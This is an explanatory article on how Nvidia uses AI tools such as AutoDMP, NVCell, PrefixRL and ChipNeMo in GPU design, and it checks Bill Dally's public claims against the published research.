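# Bill Dally on using AI to design chips at Nvidia

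## Bill Dally, the stages of chip design and his case for AI

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips many companies use to train and run AI models, and it uses AI to help design them. Much of what outsiders know about that work comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. He has led the company's research group since 2009 and chaired the computer science department at Stanford University before that. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* puts the group at roughly 300 researchers, while NVIDIA's *Innovation to Impact* gives around 400.

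Dally has given talks on the subject for several years. On 7 December 2021 he gave a keynote, *GPUs, Machine Learning, and EDA* (2021), at the Design Automation Conference, a large meeting of semiconductor engineers. In spring 2022 he described Nvidia's in-house tools at GTC, the company's conference. He presented the slides *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (2023) at a summit of DARPA, the US military's research agency, on 23 August 2023. Later that year, in a keynote at the computer-aided design conference ICCAD, he discussed ChipNeMo, a language model for Nvidia's engineers. IEEE Spectrum covered it. In March 2026 he talked with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at GTC, and in May 2026 he lectured at the National University of Singapore. Nvidia sells the GPUs on which all these tools run, so the talks also advertise its products. HPCwire's *Nvidia R&D chief on how AI is improving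 chip design* (2022) called the GTC material "a neat reverse sales pitch".

### From architecture to tape-out

A modern GPU contains tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. Engineers don't draw them one at a time. They start from a description of what the chip should do and translate it, in stages, into a pattern that a factory can print on silicon. They do most of this with electronic design automation (EDA) tools, commercial programs from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Even with these tools, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years by Dally's figures, according to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a third-party transcript of the Singapore lecture.

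In the first stage, architecture, architects decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how fast data can move between them. In Singapore, Dally described this as setting ratios, since the arithmetic units sit idle if a program needs more memory bandwidth than the architects allowed for.

Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), often in the language Verilog. RTL code specifies which values the circuit stores and how it computes new ones at each tick of the clock. The code for the central calculation can be short. Dally recalled a bioinformatics chip he built with a doctoral student, and said an engineer could write the Verilog for its core in an afternoon. The hard part was the memory system and the on-chip network around it.

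Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small reusable layout, such as a logic gate or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Each cell is designed for one process node, a generation of a factory's manufacturing technology with its own dimensions and rules. When Nvidia moves from a 7-nanometer node to a 5-nanometer one, someone has to redraw the whole library of cells. A program called NVCell, one of Dally's most frequent examples, does much of that redrawing.

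Placement gives every cell a position. Macros, which are ready-made blocks such as memories and clock generators, are the hardest to place because they are far bigger than standard cells and determine what space remains for everything else. After placement, the tools build the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing draws the remaining wires. The layout has to obey the manufacturer's design rules, which are geometric limits such as the minimum distance between two wires. Engineers judge the outcome by power, performance and area.

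Design verification means showing that the design meets its specification before manufacturing. Engineers simulate the chip and also emulate it on special hardware. Dally called verification the "really long pole" of the schedule, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. The last step is tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to the factory.

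In practice, engineers repeat these stages many times. An engineer who puts a memory block in a bad place may find out only after hours of routing and timing analysis, and then has to move it and start again. Several of the tools Dally presents shorten that loop.

### The argument from transistor cost

For decades each new process node made transistors smaller and cheaper, as Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted, so a chip company could offer more for the same money by moving to the next node. In March 2023 Dally argued that this no longer works, because a transistor now costs more in a new generation than in the one before. "You're no longer actually getting an economy from that scaling," he said, and concluded that Nvidia has to serve its customers "by being more clever on the design". The remarks appear in Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia shows new research on using AI to improve chip designs*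 (2023), a reprinted Reuters story that has no cost figures of its own to support his claim about prices.

In Singapore he made a related argument about speed. By his count, a single Nvidia GPU became 5,000 times faster at AI arithmetic over 12 years, while the factories went from 28-nanometer to 4-nanometer technology. He attributes only a threefold gain to better manufacturing, measured as performance per watt. Shorter number formats gave a 32-fold gain, because multiplying 4-bit numbers takes far less energy than multiplying 32-bit numbers. Skipping multiplications by zero doubled performance, as did joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU. Together these gains multiply to 384, which leaves a factor of about 13 for the remaining item on his list, instructions that each do more arithmetic.

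These figures make a good case that design now matters more than manufacturing. They provide little evidence about AI as a designer, since Dally attributes none of the factors to an AI tool. NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) also quotes him as saying that hardware design "still requires substantial human creativity". Evidence of what AI adds has to come from the record of the individual tools.

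### Predicting what a slow simulation will show

In the simplest use of AI that Dally presented at GTC in 2022, people still make the design, and a neural network predicts the results of a slow simulation. Researchers train the network on earlier designs they have already simulated. The network can then estimate the results for a new design without running the simulation.

Dally's main example was voltage drop. Some voltage is lost to the resistance of a chip's power wires, and transistors that receive too little switch late or fail. A conventional tool calculates the drop from a map of where the GPU uses power, which Dally said takes three hours. The trained network takes three seconds, but someone must first convert the design into numerical inputs, a step known as feature extraction. With that step included, the job takes 18 minutes, according to Dally's remarks in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's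 GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*. An engineer with a new design therefore gets the result about ten times faster.

The network gives up some accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU powered AI improves GPU designs* puts it at 94 percent accurate but doesn't define the measure. The definition matters because a chip can fail at its weakest point. A 6 percent error spread evenly over the chip may be harmless, but the same average error concentrated in the few spots with the lowest voltage could hide a fault. The network suits the many rough comparisons engineers make while they are still changing the layout, but it would be risky as the only check before tape-out. Dally is the only source for both the times and the accuracy.

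Parasitics are the unwanted capacitance and resistance that real wires and devices add to a circuit. Designers cannot measure them until the layout exists, but need them earlier to simulate the circuit properly. Dally, a former circuit designer, was especially pleased with the tool that estimates them. It is a graph neural network, which takes in objects and the links between them, so it suits circuit diagrams. According to his DARPA slides, the tool comes from a 2020 conference paper, *ParaGraph*, and its capacitance estimates are off by 15 percent on average. When engineers use the estimates in a circuit simulation, the error in the result is below 10 percent.

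Nvidia's researchers use the same type of network to predict routing congestion, the places where too many wires will have to fit into too little room. With this prediction, an engineer can move cells before the router runs for hours on a layout that cannot work. The congestion paper on Dally's slides dates from 2019, so the research was already established when he presented it at GTC.

### AutoDMP and the placement of macros

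*AutoDMP* (Agnesina, Rajvanshi and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Dally's remarks of March 2023, goes further than prediction because its software produces part of the layout. The researchers, all at Nvidia, built a system that tunes the settings of DREAMPlace, an existing placement program that Nvidia had worked on with the University of Texas at Austin.

DREAMPlace treats the positions of all macros and cells as coordinates x and y, and looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

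Σ wₑ · WL(e; x, y) + λ · D(x, y)

WL is the estimated length of wire for connection e, wₑ is the weight of that connection, and D measures crowding. Minimizing wire length alone would pull all the objects into one spot. The crowding term pushes them apart, and the program calculates it as if the objects were electric charges repelling one another. The objects start bunched together, and the program repeatedly shifts them in whatever direction lowers the sum. As it does this, it raises λ so that crowding counts for more, until hardly any overlap remains. This is gradient descent, a standard numerical method, and the program does not learn from earlier designs.

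The outcome depends so heavily on the settings that Agnesina and colleagues call it "very brittle and unpredictable". AutoDMP therefore searches over 16 settings, including the starting position of the objects, the empty margin around each macro and the limits on how fast λ may change. The upper limit on λ's growth had the largest effect. Varying it alone produced a spread in wire length equal to 27 percent of the average, compared with 6.7 percent for the next most influential setting.

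AutoDMP searches using Bayesian optimization. It tries some settings at random, sorts the results into good and poor, and then favors new settings that resemble the good group more than the poor one. It continues until it has 1,000 placements per design, running 16 at a time on a workstation with four GPUs. It scores each placement on wire length, density and congestion, and keeps those where improving one score would worsen another. From these it picks five dissimilar candidates for a commercial Cadence tool, which finishes the layout and measures the actual timing and power.

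The Reuters story mistakenly describes the Texas software, DREAMPlace, as reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Agnesina and colleagues call DREAMPlace an analytical placer, and Dally uses the same word on his DARPA slides. He lists AutoDMP there under GPU acceleration, and puts NVCell and PrefixRL, a program that designs adders and similar circuits, under "Reinforcement Learning".

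Agnesina and colleagues tested AutoDMP on open-source processor designs. The table compares layouts based on the Cadence tool's own macro placement with layouts based on AutoDMP's. The Cadence tool completed the layout in both cases. Total lateness is the sum of the amounts by which signals miss their deadlines, so closer to zero is better.

| Design | Standard cells | Macros | Wire length, Cadence → AutoDMP (m) | Total lateness, Cadence → AutoDMP (ns) |
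|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (769 MHz, denser version) | 97,000 | 133 | 4.10 → 3.92 | 102 → 97 |
| NVDLA | 145,000 | 128 | 8.89 → 8.56 | 0.043 → 0.046 |
| BlackParrot | 652,000 | 220 | 22.26 → 22.28 | 70 → 0.002 |
| MemPool Group | 2.7 million | 320 | 110.6 → 111.0 | 3,596 → 2,913 |

Wire length fell by about 4 percent on the two smaller designs and barely changed on the larger ones, where timing improved. These gains are useful, but the comparison somewhat favors AutoDMP because the researchers reported the best of five candidates against the commercial tool's default result. The main tests also used an open 45-nanometer process, many generations behind Nvidia's products. Agnesina and colleagues warn that their data show the approach is viable but are not a contest with the commercial tool, because industrial design flows are more complicated. The search also leaves the slow part of the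 job to the Cadence tool, which ran for 33 hours on MemPool Group after a search of three and a half hours.

Much of the speed comes from the GPUs, not machine learning. Nvidia's *Silicon Express Lanes*, a report on the 2021 keynote, states that DREAMPlace can place a block of 10 million cells in as little as five minutes, 43 times faster than software on ordinary processors. Dally's DARPA slides list a speedup of more than 1,000 for "logic simulation, placement" together. Nvidia itself attributes the thousandfold figure to a logic simulator called GATSPI and gives a much smaller one for placement.

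The 2021 Google paper that AutoDMP aimed to improve on did use reinforcement learning. Google's program treats placement as a game in which it sets down macros one at a time on a grid and receives a score for the result. Agnesina and colleagues found its placements impressive, but wrote that training took several days and thousands of processors. NVIDIA's *AutoDMP Optimizes Macro Placement for Chip Design with AI and GPUs* gives a far lower estimate for the training: 20 GPUs and 200 ordinary processors for more than ten hours.

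Google's findings became controversial, and researchers have kept re-examining how well the method performs. The benchmark in the table was built to test the method fairly. In 2025, a journal published an updated assessment, which the placement paper *MAGE* (2026) cites. *EGGPlacer* (2026) calls Google's work pioneering but describes the expense of training as a major challenge for such methods. Dean still cited the research as a success when he spoke with Dally in March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026).

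## Reinforcement learning for circuits: NVCell and PrefixRL

At the end of his 2023 DARPA slides, Dally credited reinforcement learning with "super-human design and productivity" and named PrefixRL and NVCell as the examples. NVCell mainly saves labor, while PrefixRL mainly makes circuits smaller or faster. In both, the part that learns, called the agent, changes a design one step at a time.

### How NVCell lays out a cell

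All the cells in a library have the same height, so the aim is to make each one narrow. A cell's two types of transistor, PMOS and NMOS, sit in two parallel rows. Laying out the cell means choosing their order and then connecting them in very little space. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes a program that places the transistors, proposes wiring and fixes whatever breaks the design rules.

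For placement, NVCell uses simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes. Each change swaps two transistors, moves one, or flips one so that its two ends trade sides. Flipping can save width because neighboring transistors can share a contact when their facing ends connect to the same wire. After each change, the program calculates a score from the cell's width, the expected difficulty of wiring and any violated constraints. It keeps changes that improve the score. Early in the run, it also accepts some that make the score worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement.

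The program estimates wiring difficulty by drawing a line from the leftmost to the rightmost point of each connection and counting how many lines cross each column. That estimate misses cells that fail because a transistor cannot reach the lowest metal layer, so Ren and colleagues trained a neural network on placements the router had already attempted. The network is slow and runs only in the last steps of annealing, but using it produced successful layouts for another 9.5 percent of the cells.

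A genetic algorithm then proposes the wiring. A conventional router connects the transistors in random orders to create the first generation of candidates. The algorithm picks two of them, combines pieces of their wiring, changes some pieces at random and has the router fill in the missing connections. The learned agent tries to repair the result. Candidates with the fewest missing connections and rule violations survive into the next generation, and the process stops when one has no violations.

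The agent works only on the lowest routing layer, where the rules are hardest to satisfy. Its setup has these parts:

- **State:** the wires already on that layer, the positions of the violations, and a mask for routing.
- **Action:** the square of the grid where the agent adds metal next.
- **Reward:** a small penalty for every step and a large positive amount when violations disappear.

Ren (2024), in *Introduction to AI for Chip Design*, showed a three-step repair of a layout with six violations. The agent first adds a piece of metal that leaves the count at six, for a reward of 0. The second piece cuts the count to three and the third removes the rest, each for a reward of 3. The total reward is 6. The slide omits the step penalty; with a penalty of c per step, the total would be 6 − 3c. A program that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected the first piece. Reinforcement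 learning maximizes the total reward, so the agent can learn moves that help only later.

Ren and colleagues trained this agent on a single flip-flop, with the wires in many random arrangements. It then worked on every other cell they tried. They attribute this to violations being local, with the same small patterns of conflicting wires appearing in all cells. At GTC in 2022, Dally called the task "a video game for fixing design rule errors in a standard cell", according to PC Gamer.

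In the same remarks, he said that Nvidia also uses reinforcement learning to place the transistors, but the published record is less clear. The 2021 paper includes a learned placer, which takes seconds where annealing can take over an hour. On cells it had not seen in training, it matched annealing's width 84 percent of the time, and 91 percent after extra training on each cell. Dally's DARPA slides give 97 percent. But Halepete, in a 2022 Nvidia keynote, labeled the learned placer "in progress", and the 2023 version of NVCell still used annealing. Learning clearly contributes to NVCell, but the system also relies heavily on older search methods.

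### Published results and later versions

The 2021 program produced clean layouts for over 92 percent of more than 1,000 single-row cells in an industrial library. A clean layout matches the circuit diagram and breaks no design rules. Of the generated cells, 15 percent were narrower than the library's own, by one to eight columns, under 2 percent were wider, and the rest were the same width. Ren and colleagues point out that the library's designers had not made every cell as narrow as possible, so some of the narrower cells were compared with layouts that were not designed for minimum width.

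The program could not handle multi-row cells, which spread their transistors over several pairs of rows. These cells have become more common as rows have gotten shorter, leaving less room for wires.

*NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 hard-to-wire cells, with between 14 and 114 transistors each, for which the original NVCell produced no clean layouts. Nvidia's researchers first introduced a congestion measure that counts, for each small window of the cell, the contacts that need access to the lowest metal layer and the wires that have to pass through. This raised the number of clean cells to 26. Adding a graph neural network that predicts where wiring will fail raised it to 60. Also letting the router choose the positions of the cell's external pins, which the original had fixed during placement, raised it to 82.

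NVCell 2 produced clean layouts for 98.9 percent of the library's more than 1,000 cells. It made 13.9 percent of the cells smaller than the library's versions and 4.3 percent larger. None of the three additions uses reinforcement learning, which Ho and colleagues listed as a direction for future research.

A year later, in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, Ho and Ren (2024) used GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, to guide NVCell's layouts. They gave the model a description of the circuit, the current layout and advice from experienced designers. The model proposes which transistors should sit close together. It can call small programs that list the transistors on a given wire or score a proposed grouping, and it has up to 15 rounds to improve its answer. NVCell then lays out the cell according to the grouping.

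Ho and Ren tested the method on 17 complex cells in a 2-nanometer process. They started from groupings made by two versions of an earlier Nvidia network, one trained on 2-nanometer layouts and the other on 5-nanometer layouts. Those groupings had given 13 and 16 clean cells, respectively. With the language model, all 17 were clean. Cell area fell by less than 5 percent on average and by 19.4 percent at most, and about as many cells kept their width as became narrower. The test compared the method with Nvidia's earlier one, not with an experienced designer's work on the same cells.

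*TOPCELL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland project with Nvidia co-authors, returned to reinforcement learning. It uses a language model to change the circuit diagram before layout begins. The model picks one internal wire, and a fixed algorithm rearranges the transistors around it without changing the cell's function. During training, the model proposes several wires for the same cell. A neural network estimates whether NVCell 2 could route each resulting circuit, and training makes the model more likely to repeat choices that score above the group's average.

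The trained model changed cells that NVCell 2 had been unable to route, and 77.3 percent of them became routable. The same model reached 53.0 percent before this training, and the much larger GPT-5 reached 56.1 percent. So roughly half of these cells needed only some valid rearrangement, and training added the other 24 percentage points. The test cells were variants that the researchers generated from three-input functions, which are simpler than the large flip-flops that cause NVCell the most trouble.

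### Eighty person-months and one night

Dally's 2022 quality figures are close to the published ones. PC Gamer reported that NVCell could move 92 percent of the library without errors and that 12 percent of those cells were smaller than the human designs. The paper's figure for smaller cells is 15 percent.

His labor figures have no such support and have changed over the years. According to NVIDIA's account of the December 2021 keynote, the program did in a couple of days what had taken a 10-person team months. At GTC in 2022 he compared about ten people working for "the better part of a year" with a couple of GPUs running for a few days. In March 2026 he said that a library has 2,500 to 3,000 cells and used to take eight people about ten months, or 80 person-months. Now, he said, "it's overnight on one GPU". PC Gamer reported the remarks in *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia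 leans on AI pretty hard*.

The estimate of human labor is believable. At 20 working days a month, 80 person-months come to 1,600 days, or a little over half a day per cell. Ho and colleagues wrote in their conference slides on NVCell 2 that engineers did layout "mostly by hand" and that a library took a few months.

Dally's account of the computing is harder to match with the papers. Finishing in one 12-hour night would leave about 15 seconds per cell. The 2021 version of NVCell took between a few seconds and a few minutes on most cells, and a couple of hours on the largest. It ran on a server with CPUs, and the researchers used a GPU to train the agents. NVCell 2 was more than four times slower at placement. Dally said Nvidia was "up to NVCell 2 or 3 now", so a newer and faster version may explain the difference, but only his statement supports the one-night figure.

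The figure also leaves out the work that engineers still do. In 2022 Dally said that they finish the 8 percent of cells that NVCell cannot. In a library of 3,000 cells, that is 240, which would take more than six person-months at the old average pace. They would probably take longer, because the program fails on the hardest cells. NVCell 2's failure rate of 1.1 percent would leave only about 30, plus any multi-row cells.

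NVCell also takes work to prepare. Nvidia's researchers have worked on it for years, and for each new process someone has to supply a program that checks the new design rules. The learned parts also need example layouts, which are scarce early in a new process. Ho and Ren had only 124 clean layouts for training at 2 nanometers. After layout, engineers still have to simulate the timing and power of each cell before anyone can use it in a chip.

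Dally also said that NVCell "matches or exceeds the human" in size, power consumption and delay. The two NVCell papers compare size with the human library but don't compare power or delay. According to Ren's slides, the rule-fixing agent is part of the layout generator Nvidia uses in production. If Dally's baseline of 80 person-months is right, Nvidia would save most of that work even if people spent ten person-months finishing a library. But "overnight" describes only the computer's share of the job, and the library takes longer to be ready.

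### How PrefixRL designs an adder

An adder works through two binary numbers column by column, and the slow part is the carry. In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost column, 1 + 1, generates a carry. The next two columns, each 1 + 0, pass it along to the leftmost column, 0 + 0, which makes the result 1000. The leftmost digit therefore depends on all the columns to its right.

To speed this up, the circuit gives each column two bits. The bit g is 1 if the column generates a carry, and p is 1 if it would pass on a carry from the right. A combining node merges the bits of one group of columns with those of the group to its right:

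(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or (p and g′), p and p′)

The merged group produces a carry if its left part generates one, or if the left part passes on a carry from the right part.

A 4-bit adder with columns numbered 0 to 3 from the right needs the merged bits for columns 1–0, 2–0 and 3–0. A serial chain calculates 1–0, then includes column 2, then column 3. It has 3 combining nodes, and the signal passes through all of them, so its depth is 3. The Sklansky adder, a human design from 1960, calculates 1–0 and 3–2 at the same time. It then merges both column 2 and 3–2 with 1–0, also at the same time. This takes 4 nodes but has a depth of only 2. At 64 bits, the serial chain has 63 nodes and a depth of 63, while the Sklansky adder has 192 nodes and a depth of 6.

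An enormous number of other arrangements lie between these two. Counting nodes doesn't show which is best, because software later resizes gates, duplicates some and inserts others to strengthen signals, all of which affects the final area and delay. PrefixRL therefore evaluates each arrangement by the circuit this step, called physical synthesis, produces.

The agent receives the arrangement as a grid with one square for each possible group of columns. At each step, it adds or deletes one node. Dally's slides show the agent adding node (3,2) to a 4-bit adder, which turns the serial chain into the Sklansky design. After each action, a program restores any nodes or connections the circuit needs to add correctly, so every adder the agent makes gives correct sums, though it may be slow or bulky.

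A synthesis tool then builds the circuit and measures it. The reward is the improvement over the previous circuit, and a weight w between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

reward = w · (reduction in area) + (1 − w) · (reduction in delay)

The agent uses Q-learning. For every possible addition or deletion, a neural network estimates the total future improvement in area and, separately, in delay. NVIDIA trained several agents that weighted area and delay differently, producing adders that ranged from small and slow to large and fast.

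Training PrefixRL takes a lot of computation, because synthesizing one 64-bit adder takes about 35 seconds. NVIDIA reports that the simulations needed 256 CPUs for each GPU and that training for the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 GPU hours. If that ratio held throughout, training also took about 8 million CPU hours. That much computation is easier to justify for an adder than for most circuits, because a GPU contains so many adders.

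### "20 or 30% better than the human designs"

NVIDIA's best 64-bit adder had 25 percent less area than one from a leading EDA tool with the same delay. The company says its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy, so the number of distinct designs may be much smaller. If each copy took up 51 square microns, the area of a 64-bit adder on Dally's slides, together they would cover about 0.7 square millimeters of a roughly 800-square-millimeter chip.

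In March 2026 Dally told Dean that PrefixRL's circuits are "20 or 30% better than the human designs". The size of the gain is consistent with the published results, but the 25 percent figure compares PrefixRL with a commercial tool. According to Ren's slides, PrefixRL also beats "well known adder architectures", which people invented. Neither comparison is with an adder that an engineer tuned by hand for the same place in the same chip.

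The 25 percent improvement is in area at equal delay. Dally's 2023 slides instead show delay at equal area falling from 550 to 320 picoseconds, a reduction of 42 percent. Dally said in 2026 that Nvidia wants an adder that "barely meets timing" and is otherwise as small and economical as possible, so area at equal delay is the more relevant measure.

He then called the circuits "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with". NVIDIA does describe the best arrangements as irregular, whereas the classic human designs follow a simple repeating pattern. But engineers had long used software to look for adders between the classic types. *PrefixAgent* (2025), which describes a language-model method for designing adders, cites a 1990 procedure for converting a serial adder into a faster one "or anything in-between". One would expect odd-looking adders from any program that searches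 for low area and delay without requiring a regular pattern, so they are weak evidence of an ability that only AI has.

### Methods that beat PrefixRL

Nvidia researchers have since found a method that needs less computation. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to turn each adder into a list of numbers and back again. A second network predicts the adder's quality from those numbers. The program adjusts the numbers to improve the predicted quality, turns the result back into an adder and synthesizes it to measure its actual quality. It then retrains both networks with the new data. Because the predictions are reliable only near adders the networks were trained on, the program penalizes moving the numbers too far from theirs.

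The table shows the median cost, over five runs, of the best 64-bit adder each method found in fewer than 70,000 simulations. Cost combines area and delay, and each column weights delay differently. Lower is better.

| Method | Delay weight 0.33 | Delay weight 0.66 | Delay weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitVAE | 4.54 | 4.31 | 3.58 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.65 | 4.44 | 3.60 |
| PrefixRL | 4.72 | 4.63 | 3.70 |
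| Bayesian optimization | 4.94 | 4.66 | 3.72 |

CircuitVAE usually needed less than half as many simulations as PrefixRL to find an equally good adder. More surprisingly, a plain genetic algorithm, which uses no neural network, also beat PrefixRL at all three weights. This suggests that much of PrefixRL's success comes from testing many candidates with a real synthesis tool, and that reinforcement learning is only one way of choosing them. The differences are modest, with a gap of 3 to 7 percent between PrefixRL and CircuitVAE, and PrefixRL might have gained more from a larger simulation budget.

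Song and colleagues also designed 31-bit adders for a real circuit in an 8-nanometer process. They optimized the adders with open-source software, then had a commercial tool synthesize the best ones. These adders beat both the commercial tool's own adders and common human designs on area and delay.

This is not an independent replication of PrefixRL, since five of the seven CircuitVAE authors also worked on PrefixRL. Researchers elsewhere have worked on the same problem with their own methods. For example, *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also treats design as a game for reinforcement learning and extends the approach to multipliers. Such work supports the general approach but cannot confirm the 25 percent saving or the circuits in Hopper, because outsiders don't have Nvidia's cell libraries or chip designs.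 They face the same obstacle with NVCell, where Ho and colleagues even renamed the cells in their paper to protect intellectual property.

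## ChipNeMo: a language model for Nvidia's engineers

ChipNeMo is a large language model that produces text for Nvidia's chip designers, whereas NVCell and PrefixRL produce parts of a chip. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that can answer questions and write text and code. Nvidia took existing models and trained them further on its own design documents, a method called domain adaptation. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), which Dally co-authored, describes the work.

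### Three base models, one name

Published accounts of ChipNeMo's size differ because Nvidia applied much the same method to several base models. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

Dally's August 2023 slides show ChipNeMo built on a 43-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's NeMo line. Merritt gives the same size in *Silicon Volley*, Nvidia's October 2023 announcement, as does IEEE Spectrum. A separate Nvidia slide deck lists an in-house 43-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The paper released with the announcement covers models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, built on LLaMA 2, which Meta had made available for anyone to download. A later version of the paper added a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, which is the one *ChipAlign* (2024) describes.

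All these sizes are therefore correct, but the published scores are for the LLaMA 2 versions, not the 43-billion-parameter model Dally described to reporters in 2023.

### How Nvidia trained it

Liu and colleagues collected 23.1 billion tokens of internal material. About half was design source code, and the rest included documentation, bug reports and the code engineers use for verification. They then reduced the share of code and repeated the documentation two to four times, so that documentation made up 34 percent of the training text. To preserve the model's general skills, they also added Wikipedia articles and public code, which made up about 9 percent of the final 24.1 billion tokens.

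In the first stage, the model reads this text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. Meta had trained the base model the same way, so Nvidia was continuing that training on different text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this took 4,940 GPU hours, or about a day and a half on 128 GPUs, compared with 368,640 GPU hours for Meta's original training.

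Further training can also damage a model. When the researchers made the adjustments at each training step up to 60 times larger, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 25.5 percent on chip-design questions instead of 49.8 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test with four options per question fell to 26.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

With small adjustments, the 13-billion-parameter model improved from 43.6 to 67.9 percent on multiple-choice questions about Nvidia's designs. On questions about general circuit design, it improved only from 55.5 to 56.8 percent. The training evidently taught it facts about Nvidia's chips but very little about circuits in general.

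The second stage, instruction tuning, turns a program that continues text into one that answers requests. Nvidia used 128,000 general examples and 1,152 written by its own experts. The sum above still applies, but it includes only the answer's tokens. The order of the stages matters. When the researchers applied the first stage to a model that had already learned to chat, the model became useless for the intended tasks.

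Nvidia added retrieval to help ChipNeMo answer questions about designs. A much smaller model compares the engineer's question with 67,000 short passages from about 1,800 documents and picks the eight that seem most relevant, which ChipNeMo receives along with the question. The researchers trained the smaller model on questions that a language model wrote about randomly chosen passages. The smaller model learned to match each question with its passage and to reject similar passages that didn't answer it.

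### Answering engineers' questions

Nvidia's designers wrote 88 questions about chip specifications, test procedures and the company's software for building designs, along with reference answers. Human evaluators scored each response out of 10, and the table gives the averages. The last two columns split the results with retrieval by whether the search found the right passage.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Passage found | Passage missed |
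|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 2.33 | 6.46 | 7.68 | 3.72 |
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion | 5.21 | 7.40 | 7.86 | 6.36 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 2.35 | 7.40 | 8.38 | 5.20 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, retrieval alone helped more than further training alone. With retrieval, the large general model matched ChipNeMo. The general model was better at using a correct passage, while ChipNeMo did better when the search failed, because its training had already covered some of the material.

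The averages imply that the search succeeded on about 61 of the 88 questions. It would probably succeed less often in daily use, because designers had taken some of the questions directly from passages in the documents. Liu and colleagues note that engineers' real questions often don't match any one passage.

One of the paper's sample answers contains a mistake. ChipNeMo was asked for an assertion, a line of code that raises an alarm during simulation if a rule is broken. The rule was that signal A must become true within five cycles of signal B. ChipNeMo's code instead checks that B follows A, so it would raise no alarm if B occurred and A never did, which is the fault the engineer wanted to catch. The answer is fluent and has the right syntax, so a junior designer could easily miss the error.

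### Writing scripts for design tools

Engineers control EDA tools with scripts, and learning the commands takes time. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of script. One is written in Python and uses an internal Nvidia library. The other is written in Tcl, an older scripting language, and runs a leading commercial tool for timing analysis.

The easy and medium tasks needed one to four lines of code, and a program compared the results with a reference answer. The hard tasks came from real work and needed tens of lines. At first the models could not solve some of them, so the researchers added hand-picked explanations of the necessary functions to each request. Engineers then judged how much of each script was correct.

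| Model | Python, easy (150 tasks) | Python, medium (30) | Python, hard (10) | Tcl, hard (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 7% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion | 44% | 39% | 41% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 3% | 4% | 49% | 18% |

The general models almost always failed the short Python tasks because they had not been trained on Nvidia's private library. When the request explained the library's functions, the larger general model did better than ChipNeMo in Python, though with ten tasks the difference is too small to mean much. It still did poorly in Tcl. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which probably contained little Tcl code.

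In its introduction, the paper claims "more than 50% correctness" for scripts, but every score in its detailed results is below 50 percent. An engineer using the 2023 model would have had to correct most scripts before running them.

### Bug reports and BugNeMo

When a test fails, Nvidia records the failure in an internal database, and the report can grow to many pages of logs and comments. ChipNeMo writes one summary for engineers and another for managers, and suggests who should act next. The 2023 models could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the software cut long reports into pieces, had the model summarize each piece, and then had it summarize the summaries until one remained.

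The test used 40 reports that are hard to summarize quickly, and people rated the results on a seven-point scale.

| Model | Technical summary | Summary for managers | Suggested person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 3.79 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion | 4.61 | 4.24 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 4.92 | 4.58 | 3.91 |

The larger general model did better in all three comparisons. A bug report contains most of the information a summary needs, so training on Nvidia's other documents helps less here. Yet Dally told IEEE Spectrum that he expected the earliest productivity gains from bug summarization, and according to Merritt, it was the use Nvidia's engineers had received best. Much of its value may have been available without that training.

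In a March 2026 talk, Dally referred to "a series of LLMs" called ChipNeMo and BugNeMo. According to Computer Weekly's account, ChipNeMo summarizes bug reports and automatically sends them to the right designers. Dally gave no accuracy figure for the routing and did not explain how BugNeMo differs from ChipNeMo. In 2023, suggesting whom to assign a bug to was the weakest of the three bug tasks, scoring below the midpoint of the scale. If a report goes to the wrong designer, that person loses time reading and rejecting it, and the right one learns of the bug later. Routing also has to keep up with people who change teams or leave, and those changes can't be learned from old bug reports.

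### From "a couple percent" to "a very patient mentor"

Dally's first public claims about productivity were modest. *Nvidia Trains LLM on Chip Design* (Ward-Foxton, 2023) quotes him saying that even "a couple percent improvement in productivity" would justify the project, although Nvidia was aiming for much more. He told IEEE Spectrum that 5 percent would be "a huge win". Volunteers were using ChipNeMo and Dally saw positive signs, but Nvidia could not yet claim that gain, and the system wasn't ready for the long trial needed to measure its value.

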